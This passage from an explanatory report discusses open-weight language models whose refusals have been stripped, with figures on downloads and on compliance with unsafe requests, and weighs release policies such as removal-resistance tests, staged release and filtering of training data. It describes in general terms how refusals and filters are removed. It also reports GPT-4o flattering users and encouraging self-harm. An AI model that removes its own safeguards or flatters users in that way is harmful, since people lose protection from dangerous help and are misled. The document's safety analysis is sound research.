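The figure is a rough indication. The search terms included "roleplay", and a roleplay model may still have its refusals. People also republish the same altered model in several compressed versions, which inflates the count. But the search missed models on other sites and those whose makers didn't advertise that they had altered them. Download numbers are also unreliable because one person may download a file many times and some repositories hide the totals. Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page notice on the paper in January 2026,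 so anyone who relies on an exact figure should check it against that notice.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests. On average, they complied with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models, so the labels do indicate greater, though incomplete, compliance. Compliance didn't depend much on size. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion, though FAR.AI's results suggest that the larger ones would have given more knowledgeable answers.

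More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for ordinary consumer computers. Commercial services rarely offered uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models available through a large service that resells access. Most use is therefore probably private, on machines that no company can monitor.

The top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so a hosting site could affect most of the traffic by restricting a small number of accounts. But it could not remove the copies that people already have, and the remaining providers could take over. A site that removed everything labelled "uncensored" would also remove models that researchers use to study safety, and would encourage other providers to change their labels.

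### Deciding what to publish

The case for open weights is strong. Almost everything researchers know about how refusal works inside a model comes from models whose weights they could examine and change. Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with risks, point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. They also argue that open weights spread power, since a few companies no longer decide who can use capable models and how. A hospital or a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone, and can keep using the model if the developer withdraws it.

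That permanence is also the main danger. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Developers can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model but can't recall the old copies. They also can't rely on filters that check requests and replies, because anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

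It would therefore make sense for a developer to try to remove its own model's refusals before anyone else can. Casper and colleagues list such tests among the open technical problems because researchers don't yet agree on how to run them. A counter-terrorism proposal from August 2026 also included tests of how well refusals resist removal. Developers would publish the results, and would restrict or abandon a release if the refusals were easy to remove and the model had dangerous abilities.

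Such a test could easily make a model seem safer than it is. The result of an edit depends partly on luck, as Young found when he repeated his, and a model can pass one test and fail another, as Qwen3 14B did. A developer with a product to launch also has little reason to look for the strongest attack. The test would have to include both editing and fine-tuning, ideally by people outside the company, and measure what the altered model can do as well as whether it refuses. On present evidence, the refusals would probably be removed eventually.

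It is more useful to assume that refusals will be removed and ask how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 and concluded that even a version deliberately trained for misuse would not substantially advance what open-weight models could already do. This conclusion is relative to other models, so gpt-oss could still be dangerous. The comparison is a reasonable basis for a single release decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can add a little danger and raise the baseline for the next.

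Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. This puts the irreversible step, publication, last. But it also delays the benefits of openness, and it can't reveal misuse that only becomes possible once people can alter the model.

Siddiqui and colleagues think part of the problem is that developers use alignment for two jobs. Alignment tries to make a model follow human intentions and values, which depend on context. A question about a poison may be fine from a toxicologist but alarming from someone who has just described a grudge. Capability control, as they define it, sets hard limits that apply in every context, for instance on detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal. They argue that developers should pursue it as a separate goal, with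 controls on the training data, the model and the system around it, because each fails alone.

They also suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment, and they cite over-refusal as a sign of this. This conjecture would be hard to test because current training methods mix the two goals so thoroughly.

The three layers of control are not equally available for an open-weight model. The system around the model no longer applies once someone downloads the weights. Refusal training mostly suppresses the model's abilities rather than removing them, and people can undo it. The training data is the only layer that a user can't simply remove, so any hard limit has to depend mostly on it. A developer might therefore filter the few subjects it never wants the model to help with out of the training data, and use refusals for the much larger set of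 cases that depend on context, knowing that some users will remove those refusals.

This division would leave some legitimate users worse off. A laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens would need to get help elsewhere, perhaps from a closed model whose provider had verified the laboratory's identity. The division also wouldn't solve the problem for computer security, where the knowledge is too useful to omit and refusals can't be relied on because they are so easy to remove.
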